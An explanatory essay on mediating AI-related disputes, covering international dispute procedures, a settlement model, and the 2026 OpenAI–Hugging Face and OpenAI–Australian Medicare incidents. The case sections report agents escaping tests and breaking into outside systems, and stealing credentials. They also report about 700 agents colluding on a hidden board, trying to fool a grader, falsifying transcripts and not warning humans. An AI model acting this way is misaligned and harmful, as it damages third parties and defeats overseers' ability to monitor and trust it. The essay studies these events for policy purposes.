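# Mediating disputes over AI capabilities and AI incidents between states and companies

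## What mediation is and what AI disputes are about

Mediation is negotiation assisted by a person or body outside the dispute, who may suggest terms but cannot impose them. States have long used it, along with several related procedures, in disputes over borders, rivers and ships. Disputes over AI now arise when one company's AI system breaks into another company's computers, a government demands to test a model before its release, or one country accuses another's firms of copying its best models. The parties may be two states, a state and a company, or two companies. Few of the AI disputes that arose in 2026 had a mediator in the strict sense. Whether one could have helped depends on what kinds of help exist, who can use them, and whether any settlement was possible.

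### From good offices to court judgment

Article 33 of the United Nations Charter obliges the parties to any dispute that could endanger international peace to seek a solution by negotiation, enquiry, mediation, conciliation, arbitration, judicial settlement, regional bodies or "other peaceful means of their own choice". Because the parties choose the means, no state has to use mediation or conciliation unless it has already bound itself to do so, as a speaker from the legal office of the United Nations (2018) explained. Article 33 does not mention good offices, the lightest form of help, but the United Nations' *Handbook on the Peaceful Settlement of Disputes between States* (1992) notes that the General Assembly put it on an equal footing with the other means in 1982.

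Good offices means bringing the parties into contact without proposing terms. Switzerland did this in the conflict between France and Algeria from 1960 to 1962. The go-between usually meets each side alone, learns its position and carries it to the other. In practice, this is hard to distinguish from mediation. *A Manual for UN Mediators*, from the UN's training institute, UNITAR, counts everything from passing on a message to direct mediation as the Secretary-General's good offices. In the 1962 talks over West New Guinea, a go-between whose job was to help draft an agenda concluded that he would have to work out the whole agreement.

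A mediator proposes terms. In January 1979 Chile and Argentina accepted Cardinal Antonio Samoré as mediator in their dispute over the Beagle Channel, at the southern tip of South America. A binding arbitration award in 1977 had not ended the dispute, and the two states disagreed over how to carry it out. Procedures such as mediation and arbitration can be ranked from weak to strong by how much the third party decides, but that ranking is a poor guide to which will work.

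An inquiry is an impartial finding of fact, made without deciding who must pay or change. The classic example followed an incident in October 1904, when a Russian fleet on its way to fight Japan fired on British trawlers near the Dogger Bank in the North Sea, having mistaken them for Japanese torpedo boats. It killed two fishermen and sank a boat. France suggested a commission, and Britain and Russia agreed on five admirals, from the British, Russian, American, French and Austrian navies. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Dogger Bank Case*, the two governments also asked the admirals to decide who was responsible, which goes beyond inquiry in the strict sense. The report, printed in Choate (1905), *Ambassador Choate to the Secretary of State*, was ready three months after the agreement. The majority found that there had been no torpedo boats nearby and that the firing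 was unjustifiable, but the Russian commissioner disagreed. The report's final paragraph said that the findings did not discredit the Russian admiral's military qualities or his humanity. Russia later paid compensation.

Governments have seldom repeated the exercise. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Fact-finding / Commissions of Inquiry* counts only five inquiries administered by the court since 1899, the latest in 1961–62. The UN set up its own panel for inquiry and conciliation in 1949, but no state had used it by 1992.

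Conciliation combines inquiry with mediation. A commission examines the dispute and recommends terms that the parties may refuse. The Centre for International Law's *Australia and Timor-Leste's Landmark Maritime Boundary Conciliation Process* describes the first such proceeding under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which Timor-Leste began against Australia over their sea boundary. The convention lets one side start the procedure alone, so Australia had to take part but did not have to accept the commission's recommendations. The two governments reached agreement in August 2017 and signed a boundary treaty in March 2018, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's report on the case (2018).

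In arbitration, the parties choose a tribunal and bind themselves to obey its decision. After the American Civil War, the United States claimed damages from Britain for attacks on its merchant ships by the *Alabama* and other cruisers fitted out in England. In September 1872, five arbitrators in Geneva ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million but rejected the American claims for indirect losses (Library of Congress, *The Alabama Arbitration Geneva 1872*, 2023). The British arbitrator refused to sign the award and wrote a 250-page dissent, according to the introduction to *The Geneva Award in the "Alabama" Claims (1872)*. The case somewhat resembles disputes over AI because the tribunal had to decide how much "due diligence" a neutral government owed when people on its territory fitted out ships that then did damage abroad (award reproduced by Trans-Lex).

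A court judgment is also binding, but the judges are already in place and the parties have far less say over who they are. For states, the main court is the International Court of Justice in The Hague, which can hear a case only if the states involved have consented by special agreement, by a clause in a treaty or by a standing declaration. Seventy-five states had made such declarations by March 2026, according to the American Society of International Law's *International Law in Brief* (2026). The United States and China are not among them. When Nicaragua sued the United States in 1984 over military activities against it, the United States argued that the court had no jurisdiction and asked it to drop the case. The court refused and continued with the case (International Court of Justice, 1984).

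### Incidents, access and capabilities

Disputes about AI fall into three kinds, and the kind does much to decide which of these procedures could help.

The first kind of dispute concerns incidents. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, gains access it was not given, or comes close to doing either. The risk grows with AI agents, which use tools to take actions such as browsing or running code with little step-by-step direction. The parties argue over what happened, who pays and what must change. In 2026, models that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI-on-AI Incidents*, an essay from JAMS, an American firm that supplies mediators and arbitrators, observes that only a handful of engineers on each side can follow the technical causes of such an event. The company best able to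 explain its own decisions also has every reason to present them favorably. States invented inquiry for disputes of this sort.

Access disputes are about who may use or test a model, usually a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time). A government may want to examine a model before release. A customer may want to use it for something the developer's terms forbid, or a state may want to keep foreigners from using it at all. The parties often disagree about future conduct rather than the facts, so a mediator who can draft terms has more to offer than a commission of inquiry, which would have little to find.

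Capability disputes are about who copied or withheld what. The most common accusation of copying involves distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In withholding disputes, one side is accused of keeping a model, or the means to build one, from others who say they need it. Copying disputes depend heavily on facts that are hard to share. To prove its case, a company may have to reveal how it monitors its users. A state whose evidence came from its intelligence agencies may prefer to make the accusation without disclosing that evidence.

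One kind of dispute easily turns into another. For example, a company accused of copying may lose its access, and a firm that suffers a break-in may ask to inspect the model responsible.

### Who can go where

Two states can use any of the procedures above if both consent. They can also exclude subjects in advance. Under the Law of the Sea Convention, for example, a state may exclude disputes about military activities from arbitration, and governments would probably want a similar exception for military uses of AI.

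A state and a company have fewer forums for resolving a dispute. The International Court of Justice cannot hear claims from corporations, according to its *The Court at a glance*, although a state may take up a claim of one of its nationals against another state, which makes it a dispute between states. ICSID's *Convention on the Settlement of Investment Disputes* provides for conciliation and arbitration of investment disputes between a state and a foreign company. The International Organization for Mediation (IOMed), a treaty body in Hong Kong, mediates commercial and investment disputes between states and foreign companies, according to its *Scope of Cases*. IOMed's *Basic Documents* lists 19 contracting states, including China but not the United States. The Permanent Court of Arbitration also offers inquiries to mixed groups of states and private parties.

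These arrangements leave two large gaps. A foreign AI company that only sells subscriptions in a country may have made no investment there in the legal sense. And both the ICSID convention and the IOMed rules cover only disputes between a state and a national of another state, so a government in dispute with one of its own companies can use neither. The two can still go to the national courts, negotiate directly, or agree on a private mediator.

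Companies can sue each other in national courts or go to private mediation or arbitration. A clause in their contract usually provides for the mediation or arbitration. If one company's AI agent breaks into the systems of a company it has no contract with, there is no such clause, and the two must agree on a procedure after the damage, when they are least inclined to agree. IOMed is also open to companies, but only for disputes related to an international commercial relationship, which two such companies may not have.

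### When a settlement is possible

Even with a forum, the parties may have no deal to reach. The bargaining range is the set of settlements that both parties prefer to no settlement, and in some disputes it is empty.

In a hypothetical case, a company that hosts other firms' software claims 10 million from an AI developer whose agent broke into its systems. Both sides think the host has a 60 percent chance of winning in court, and a lawsuit would cost each of them 1 million whoever wins. The host expects to win 6 million on average, less 1 million in costs, so it would do better to accept any offer above 5 million. The developer expects to lose 6 million on average, plus 1 million in costs, so it would do better to settle for anything below 7 million. Any payment between 5 and 7 million is therefore better for both than going to court. That range is 2 million wide because settling saves them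 2 million in combined legal costs.

Now suppose the host puts its chance at 80 percent and the developer puts the host's chance at 40 percent. The host wants at least 8 − 1 = 7 million, and the developer will pay at most 4 + 1 = 5 million. No figure satisfies both, so both will refuse if a mediator proposes the midpoint of 6 million.

The general condition follows in two steps. Call the sum at stake D, the host's estimate of its own chance p, the developer's estimate of that same chance q, and the two sides' legal costs c and k. The host accepts no less than pD − c and the developer pays no more than qD + k. A deal exists when the first figure does not exceed the second, that is, when

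(p − q) × D ≤ c + k.

The parties can settle only if the gap between their two estimates, times the sum at stake, is no more than their combined legal costs. In the example, those costs are 2 million and the stake is 10 million, so the estimates can differ by up to 20 percentage points. If the stake were 100 million and the costs stayed the same, a difference of more than 2 points would prevent a settlement. Legal costs usually rise more slowly than the stake, so parties to disputes over very large sums have less room to disagree about the case and still settle.

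This is why shared fact-finding can make a deal possible. Suppose the host and the developer let a neutral expert read the logs of the break-in. The expert finds that the agent did what the host alleges, but also that the host had left a known hole unrepaired. The host lowers its estimate of its chance of winning from 80 to 65 percent, and the developer raises its estimate of the host's chance from 40 to 50 percent. The host now wants at least 5.5 million and the developer will pay up to 6 million, so they can settle even though they still disagree about the host's chance of winning.

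It matters that both sides see the evidence. Suppose that, in the earlier case where both began at 60 percent, the developer studies its logs alone and concludes that the host's chance is only 30 percent. Its best offer drops to 4 million while the host still wants 5 million, so the private investigation has ruled out a deal that was possible before. The developer could show the host what it found, but the host has good reason to wonder whether it left something out.

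The expert's fee is usually small next to the sum in dispute. In the Dogger Bank case, the British government spent £8,089 on the commission, including its half of the tribunal's own costs, and Russia paid £65,000 in compensation, the prime minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1906). Russia paid even though its own commissioner had rejected the central finding. A report can evidently help without persuading everyone, perhaps because it makes further refusal harder to defend.

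Adding terms other than money can also break a deadlock. Suppose that in the deadlocked case, at 80 and 40 percent, the developer also promises to warn the host at once whenever one of its agents strays. If the promise is worth 3 million to the host and costs the developer half a million, the host will take 4 million in cash and the developer will pay up to 4.5, so they can settle without either changing its view of the facts. The JAMS essay emphasizes commitments like this on testing and notification. It also recommends joint technical sessions with neutral experts, so that both sides can trust one account without publishing their secrets. JAMS sells mediation, so its enthusiasm should be discounted somewhat, but the essay concedes the main objection, that private settlement can hide from the public what went wrong. It leaves facts that need an authoritative public finding to a court, a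 regulator or an independent investigation.

This arithmetic is simplified because it assumes that both sides care only about expected money and that neither bluffs about its estimate. A company that dreads handing over its internal records in court will settle more readily, as if its legal costs were higher, while a claimant that wants a public precedent may refuse every offer. States often have no lawsuit to compare a deal with, and the alternative may be a ban, retaliation or another incident. The same logic still applies. If each side expects to do better without an agreement than the other is willing to concede, a third party must change those expectations or add something to the bargain.

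### Five tests for a third party

Five tests help to judge whether a person or body could mediate a dispute over AI. The United Nations handbook discusses versions of all five.

First, both sides must accept the particular mediator as well as the idea of mediation, because a mediator has no standing without their acceptance. Second, the third party must be technically competent. Commissions of inquiry in naval cases consisted mainly of senior naval officers, with some jurists, and a commission on an AI break-in would need people who can read a model's logs and reconstruct what an agent did. Third, it must be able to keep secrets. Confidentiality is a basic requirement of mediation between states, and under the 1907 Hague Convention a commission of inquiry sits in private unless it decides otherwise with the parties' consent. An AI company would have to trust the third party with details of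 its models and security, and a government might have to trust it with intelligence.

Leverage, the fourth test, is the power to make agreement more attractive or refusal less so. The World Bank had this power when it mediated between India and Pakistan over the rivers of the Indus basin. It proposed engineering works to increase the water supply, and when the two countries signed their treaty in 1960, the bank and a group of governments signed an agreement to finance the works. The last test is independence, which means that the third party has no stake in who wins and is not beholden to either side. Independence often conflicts with the other tests. Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them or depend on those companies for access, and a government strong enough to put pressure on an AI developer may well have developers of its own to protect.

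## OpenAI and Hugging Face: an incident between two companies

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face did not sue and no mediator took part, but the incident could easily have ended in a lawsuit. OpenAI admitted its part within days, and Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called the attack a crime. The two companies established most of the facts between themselves, and OpenAI brought in outside assessors for some of the rest.

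### Two investigations of one break-in

Hugging Face shut the intruders out on July 13 and published the first public account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on July 16. The disclosure described a break-in carried out entirely by AI agents, but the company did not yet know whose agents they were or which model drove them. The company had found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, and it had hired forensic specialists and reported the break-in to law enforcement.

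OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer. It explains in its August 26 technical report that it wanted to know whether the break-in had affected its data. On July 19 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff to odd behavior inside the company's research network, which they had no reason yet to connect with Hugging Face. The following day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and its investigators had also come across the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) writes that his favorite detail of the story is that OpenAI discovered it was the attacker by asking the victim to revoke some passwords.

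That exchange turned an unsolved crime into a dispute between two known parties. The two security teams were willing to compare their findings, so they didn't need a third party.

OpenAI (2026) acknowledged its role on July 21 and revised its account over the next five weeks. In the first post, OpenAI credited its own security team with discovering the activity and described one of the two models involved as pre-release. A week later, OpenAI wrote that this model was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and that the models had also entered four accounts on four other services.

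The August report was less flattering. On June 27 a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, the cybersecurity test that later led to the break-in. The staff on call decided the test could continue. After a second alarm in early July, OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, a day before the agents began looking for a way to Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* treated these as warnings the company had missed. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. If Hugging Face had sued for negligence, its lawyers would probably have started with that concession.

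### What Hugging Face asked for

In late July Hugging Face published a longer reconstruction of the attack. It had recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions over four and a half days, about two and a half of those days inside its own systems, according to passages skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Delangue also made two public demands of OpenAI, which The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* compared to an invoice. He wanted OpenAI to release the agents' traces, the full record of what they did, so that any researcher could study them, and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for building better defenses against such attacks.

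These are odd demands for an injured party, since both would benefit outsiders at least as much as Hugging Face. According to the Russian report *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), Delangue told CNN that he preferred them to a lawsuit because his company had about 200 employees and neither the resources nor the desire for long court battles with the largest AI developers. He also thought the field needed cooperation more than confrontation. Asked whether OpenAI had answered the request for computing power, he said only that the two sides were having good talks.

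A claimant that rules out a lawsuit bargains from a weak position, because the other side can offer little and wait. Hugging Face had in effect announced that it would do nothing if there was no deal. OpenAI still had reasons to cooperate, but most of them came from outside Hugging Face, including legal pressure that a private mediator cannot apply. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August asking for more details, CyberScoop reported, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena on August 24.

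Hugging Face got part of what it wanted. It took part in the investigation, and OpenAI contributed to its post-mortem. The traces were not released in full, but outside assessors saw many of them and published excerpts. OpenAI had still not disclosed everything when Forlini (2026) reviewed the August 26 reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. When TechSpot wrote about the two demands, including the one for $100 million, OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either.

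An unrelated deal then shifted the balance between the companies. In early September, the chip maker Nvidia announced that it was buying Hugging Face for $13 billion. The deal gives Hugging Face an owner that can afford any lawsuit. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI is a major Nvidia customer, which probably makes a suit less likely.

### Locked out of the best tools

Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the attack because the log contained more than 17,000 events. It first tried frontier models that other companies offer online. According to Hugging Face, the providers' safety filters blocked the work because it had to submit large amounts of real attack code and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers.

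Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) repeated this story, but the story rests on Hugging Face's word, and the company did not name the providers. There is still good reason to believe it, because the outside assessors who worked at OpenAI in late July and August ran into similar filters when they used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyze the agents' records. OpenAI gave them a version without the filters, which they described as crucial to their work.

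The refusals did Hugging Face little harm. It finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days, and because it ran the model on its own systems, the stolen credentials in the log never left them. It added that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

Still, the lockout became directly relevant to relations between the two companies once OpenAI turned out to be responsible for the attack. OpenAI had run the attacking models without its usual filters to measure their full ability, while Hugging Face had to investigate under the restrictions that providers place on ordinary customers. OpenAI also controlled some of the best tools for the investigation. On July 21 it announced that it had admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access program, through which security teams can apply to use its models for defense. OpenAI made this concession quickly, but Hugging Face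 had already begun its reconstruction with models it ran itself by the time OpenAI made contact.

### The outside assessment

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, agreed with OpenAI on July 29 to study how the agents had behaved. The study produced a long report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist. The report is the closest thing to an inquiry in this case, but OpenAI brought in the assessors and set many of the terms. In the Dogger Bank inquiry of 1904, by contrast, both governments agreed on who would sit on the commission.

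The assessors took no payment, but they used free credits for running OpenAI's models, which they estimated were worth about $400,000. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits.

The assessors gained access to much more material between visits. They started with about 80 transcripts (records of an agent's reasoning and actions) that OpenAI had selected, and soon had about 285. Their drafts warned that they might be missing important events, and OpenAI's own check suggested that the transcripts covered only about 30 percent of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search. In the end the assessors had about 1,300 transcripts, covering a little over 90 percent of the activity, and 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents had used to communicate. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.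 They could not question the prototype that had done most of the attacking, because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

The assessors' leverage seems to have come from the prospect of publishing a report that called its own evidence incomplete. OpenAI could have accepted such a report, but instead it invited them back twice. However, OpenAI decided what the report would cover. It chose the period from June 26 to July 13, which left out the agents' first use of unauthorized message boards in May and their later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also excluded the extent of the security breach, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's investigation, all of which Hugging Face would have needed to know about to press a claim. The Decoder reported that METR had called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. This assessment was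 narrower and did not cover how the behavior had arisen in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

Wijk and colleagues were free to describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. Their private report had more than a hundred direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited them to thirty, so they paraphrased the rest. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the assessors worried that they might discourage other companies from letting outsiders in. They write that this affected some judgment calls in drafting, though they stand by their findings.

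The findings were still worse for OpenAI than its early posts had suggested. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people had previously believed one or two agents were involved. Hugging Face could hardly have discovered this alone, because the agents had coordinated on OpenAI's side.

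The assessors also disagreed with OpenAI about the motive. In July OpenAI had written that the models broke in to get the solutions to their test, and its August report still described agents looking for solutions and other material relevant to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Many were given tasks that could not be solved in the intended way. Within hours they had found other ways to produce the right answers, but they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI was not using such a grader, so the agents could have received perfect scores by submitting the answers they already had, without accessing Hugging Face.

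This hardly affects compensation, because the damage is the same either way, but it matters more for prevention. Locking up the answers more securely would not have stopped agents that already had them.

The transcripts also differ from a July report in Fortune (2026) that the models may not even have considered what they were doing to be cheating. They show the agents discussing cheating at length. The agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined anyway because they thought it would help the group. More than 90 percent of the agents that were already active on the message board when the attack took off joined it. The assessors searched for agents that had tried to warn a human and found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it.

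These conclusions are unusually uncertain. The agents had learned to falsify parts of their own transcripts, and the assessors found falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts. All the cases they found were small and obvious tests, but they might have missed more skillful falsifications. The three assessors also had far too much material to read themselves, so they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They write that they cannot rule out that it misled them. An expert appointed by both companies would have faced the same difficulty, but might have been free to choose which model to use.

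### Would a mediator have done better?

JAMS, which sells mediation, published its essay on the case while the investigation was still under way. The author writes that litigation assumes that the harm can be traced to a specific failure, that the threat of disclosure will make the party that knows most give a full account, and that money will repair most of the damage. The author doubts that any of these assumptions holds for such incidents. An award of damages also does not address future tests that go wrong.

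A mediated deal could include joint sessions with neutral experts and enforceable promises on testing and notification. It could also give the injured company's security staff immediate access to capable models, which Hugging Face's staff had lacked. The author expects mediation to be faster than a lawsuit and less damaging to the relationship, which matters because companies that build and host AI systems will still need each other.

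OpenAI and Hugging Face managed a fair amount of this on their own. OpenAI's admission came five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, and the detailed reports were out within six weeks. A mediator would probably not have worked faster, since the parties would first have had to choose one. They also stayed on good terms, and OpenAI's July 21 post includes a statement from Delangue thanking OpenAI for its collaboration. OpenAI was already a customer of Hugging Face, so the two were not quite the strangers the essay describes.

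The incident gives more support to the argument for neutral experts. Each company hired its own specialists, and OpenAI's included the security firm CrowdStrike, which was helping OpenAI's lawyers. The only outsiders to study the agents' reasoning at length worked within limits that OpenAI had set. An expert appointed by both companies could have examined, for example, the June 27 decision to let the test continue, for which the public has only OpenAI's account. That account is frank, which is slight evidence against the essay's warning that companies describe their own conduct in the most favorable light, although OpenAI could decide how frank to be.

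Hugging Face has no promise from OpenAI that it could enforce. OpenAI's August report sets out a plan for containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response, but OpenAI can change that plan on its own. A mediator might have turned parts of it into a contract and added a duty to warn. That duty would have helped less than it seems, because OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it realized its agents were involved. The delay came earlier, when OpenAI had not noticed what its agents were doing.

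The duty would have helped only if it covered near misses. In May, during unrelated training, OpenAI's agents had found six Hugging Face users' access tokens exposed on the internet and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI could have warned Hugging Face six weeks before the break-in, but only if its staff had noticed the episode at the time and thought it serious enough to report.

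Another objection is that a private settlement hides the lessons from everyone else. The JAMS piece replies that mediation must not replace forensic investigation, mandatory reporting or the rights of third parties. That is reasonable in principle, but in practice it depends on somebody outside the mediation having both the authority and the information to investigate, and here OpenAI held most of the information.

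Publicity did some good in this case. After OpenAI's admission, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and reported its findings, and Axios notes that both Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models hacked real systems during testing. A confidential settlement in July might have delayed or prevented those disclosures. A mediator could make publication a term of the deal, and Hugging Face would probably have insisted on it, given Delangue's first demand. Other victims may prefer silence, and OpenAI's report uses only the name "Organization 1" for another company, on whose service the agents used an account to store stolen material.

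A settlement would not have kept the matter out of court either. At the end of September, the AI safety group LASST sued OpenAI over the break-in (Sunil, 2026, *OpenAI sued over AI agents’ alleged hack of Hugging Face*). The group argues that OpenAI is responsible for what its agents do and wants the court to stop them from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI says the suit is without merit.

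## Australia and OpenAI: a government and a foreign company

In a search it began after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI discovered that one of its experimental models had already hacked an Australian government website in June 2026. The website publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Medicare manages the data of more than 27 million people, according to VicNews' *An OpenAI agent hacked Medicare. Will anyone be held responsible?* (2026), but the website holds only totals and averages, and neither side has found any sign that the model saw a patient's records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was still angry, largely because OpenAI had taken so long to tell him. No mediator took part in the dispute that followed.

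### A warning that stalled twice

OpenAI had asked the model how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model was supposed to answer from published statistics. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the portal of Services Australia, which runs Medicare.

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the break-in |
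|---|---|---|
| June 18 | The agent enters the Medicare statistics portal | 0 |
| August 11 | OpenAI discovers the break-in | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia | 84 |
| September 15 | Services Australia tells the Australian Signals Directorate | 89 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of it | 93 |
| September 24 | Albanese announces it in New York | 98 |

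The first two dates come from TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* and are in American time. It was already June 19 in Canberra when the agent got in, so the September figures would each be a day lower in Australian time.

Nobody knew about the incident for the first 54 days. OpenAI then took 30 days to send its warning, which took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

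ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that OpenAI said it had spent the month "validating and investigating the facts". It then wrote to an address where members of the public can report security holes. Much as an outside researcher might, the email described a "security vulnerability" that an OpenAI model had identified and offered Services Australia a briefing. OpenAI had more senior contacts in the government. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had traveled to California in early September to meet its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*.

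Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released in November at a senator's request. The email arrived at 2:42 on a Thursday morning, and the cybersecurity team found it almost 36 hours later, in a routine check on Friday afternoon. After the weekend the team began testing whether the vulnerability was real, and on Tuesday it confirmed that it was. The same day the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, the intelligence agency that also handles national cybersecurity. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and the government's AI Safety Institute heard only on the ninth day. By then officials were also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready to.

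The Australian government's delay was shorter than OpenAI's and easier to excuse, since a mailbox for tips from strangers presumably receives many false alarms. But the government had also failed to notice the intrusion on its own. Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

### What the agent took

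The two sides largely agree about the Medicare portal. Albanese said the agent had read public and non-public files and written files to an internal server. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) adds that the model ran commands and retrieved credentials.

That last detail contradicts the September 10 email, which said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. OpenAI had spent a month checking its facts by then, so the contradiction rather weakens its excuse for the delay. Services Australia needed to know about the credentials early because an agency that believes its passwords are safe has less reason to change them.

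The accounts also differ on three other websites that the agents used. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026) reports Marles as saying that the agent had behaved at those sites as a member of the public might. OpenAI's statement a few days later, much of which IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces, was less reassuring. It said that in Victoria, agents had found an exposed access key and used it to query a health department reporting system. OpenAI was unsure whether outsiders should have had access to that information. The crime statistics bureau of New South Wales had returned configuration details and logs along with its public figures. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents had tried and failed to get around access controls.

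OpenAI admitted to more than the government had accused it of. This is to OpenAI's credit, but it also shows how much the government depended on the company for the facts. When Albanese spoke in New York, he did not know about dozens of other cases of AI agents getting into places they should not have, according to FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing*. The government had its own forensic investigation, with help from the Signals Directorate, but has not published the full report of its review. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

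### Late notice as a grievance

Ministers called the damage minor from the start, and Albanese still did in November. He complained to Altman that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government and had then done so through a public mailbox.

Late notification causes harm regardless of what the intruder took. For 84 days, Services Australia did not know about a vulnerability in its server that a less benign intruder could have exploited. An agency that learns of a break-in after three months may also find that its logs from the time are gone. And OpenAI had in effect decided how serious the matter was, leaving the government no chance to decide for itself.

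A company has some reason to check before it notifies a government. Information Age reports that OpenAI found the break-in during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. If a company passed on every suspicion from such a search, governments would soon learn to ignore its warnings. But this justifies a delay of only a few days, and perhaps a brief first notice with the details to follow. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, conceded the point before an Australian parliamentary committee on October 6, saying the company had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information".

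How serious an incident must be before one party has to warn another is a harder problem, and governments face it between themselves too.

### Australia's options

Australia could have turned to its criminal law, regulators or civil courts, or complained directly to OpenAI or the US government. Only the direct complaint to OpenAI produced results.

A criminal case against OpenAI would probably be hard to prove. Australia punishes unauthorized access to restricted data with up to two years in prison, but the prosecution must prove that a person intended to cause the access and knew it was unauthorized. OpenAI says it neither authorized nor intended what the model did. Under the federal Criminal Code, a company can be guilty through its employees, agents and officers, but an AI agent is probably not an "agent" in that sense, because the word means someone who acts for the company in law. Prosecutors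 can also rely on a corporate culture that encouraged or tolerated the offense, but they would need evidence that OpenAI tolerated break-ins by its models, and most of that evidence would be in California.

Nobody has tested these arguments. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that in September Albanese promised urgent advice on whether to refer the matter to the police. In November the Australian Federal Police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. The government, as the victim, could have made such a report itself. Albanese gave no direct answer when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

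Regulators had even fewer grounds to act. Australia's privacy regulator deals with personal information, and the agent apparently took none. No regulator was specifically responsible for AI models. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told The Straits Times that Australia had no federal oversight of them.

A civil claim might have recovered the cost of investigating and repairing the portal, and a court could have ordered OpenAI to hand over its records. But Australian courts are cautious about awarding damages for negligence when the loss is purely financial, and it is unclear whether trespass to goods covers commands sent to a server. OpenAI could also have pointed out that the portal was outdated and had a security flaw. The minister responsible has since asked for the portal's data to be moved to a newer platform, according to Information Age's *OpenAI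 agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

Australia's public complaints were about OpenAI's conduct, and a payment would not have addressed them. The two sides could easily have settled a claim for money, since the sum was probably small compared with the legal costs.

Albanese raised the breach with Altman by phone while he was in New York. Altman admitted that the company had not done enough, and a public apology followed within a week. A prime minister can get this kind of response because he can embarrass a company worldwide and is about to write the rules it must follow. OpenAI also had business to protect, since the government had earlier welcomed a $7 billion AI infrastructure deal involving the company (Charlton, Chalmers and Ayres, *$7 billion infrastructure deal to boost AI in Australia*).

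The same deal gave the government a reason to be gentle with OpenAI. The government wants AI companies to train their models in Australia, partly because it thinks this would give it more influence over them. The parliamentary committee also had limited power. Altman declined to appear before it, and Kwon came instead.

Washington could have put pressure on OpenAI or helped Australian investigators get evidence. It had its own grievance, because rogue agents had also got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. But President Trump had just given a speech at the United Nations attacking calls to slow AI down, and his government was already at odds with Australia over its rules for social media companies. There is no public sign that Australia complained to Washington about the breach.

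### Why the United States is not responsible

Australia could have made a legal claim against the United States only if the break-in counted as an act of the US government, or if that government had broken a duty of its own.

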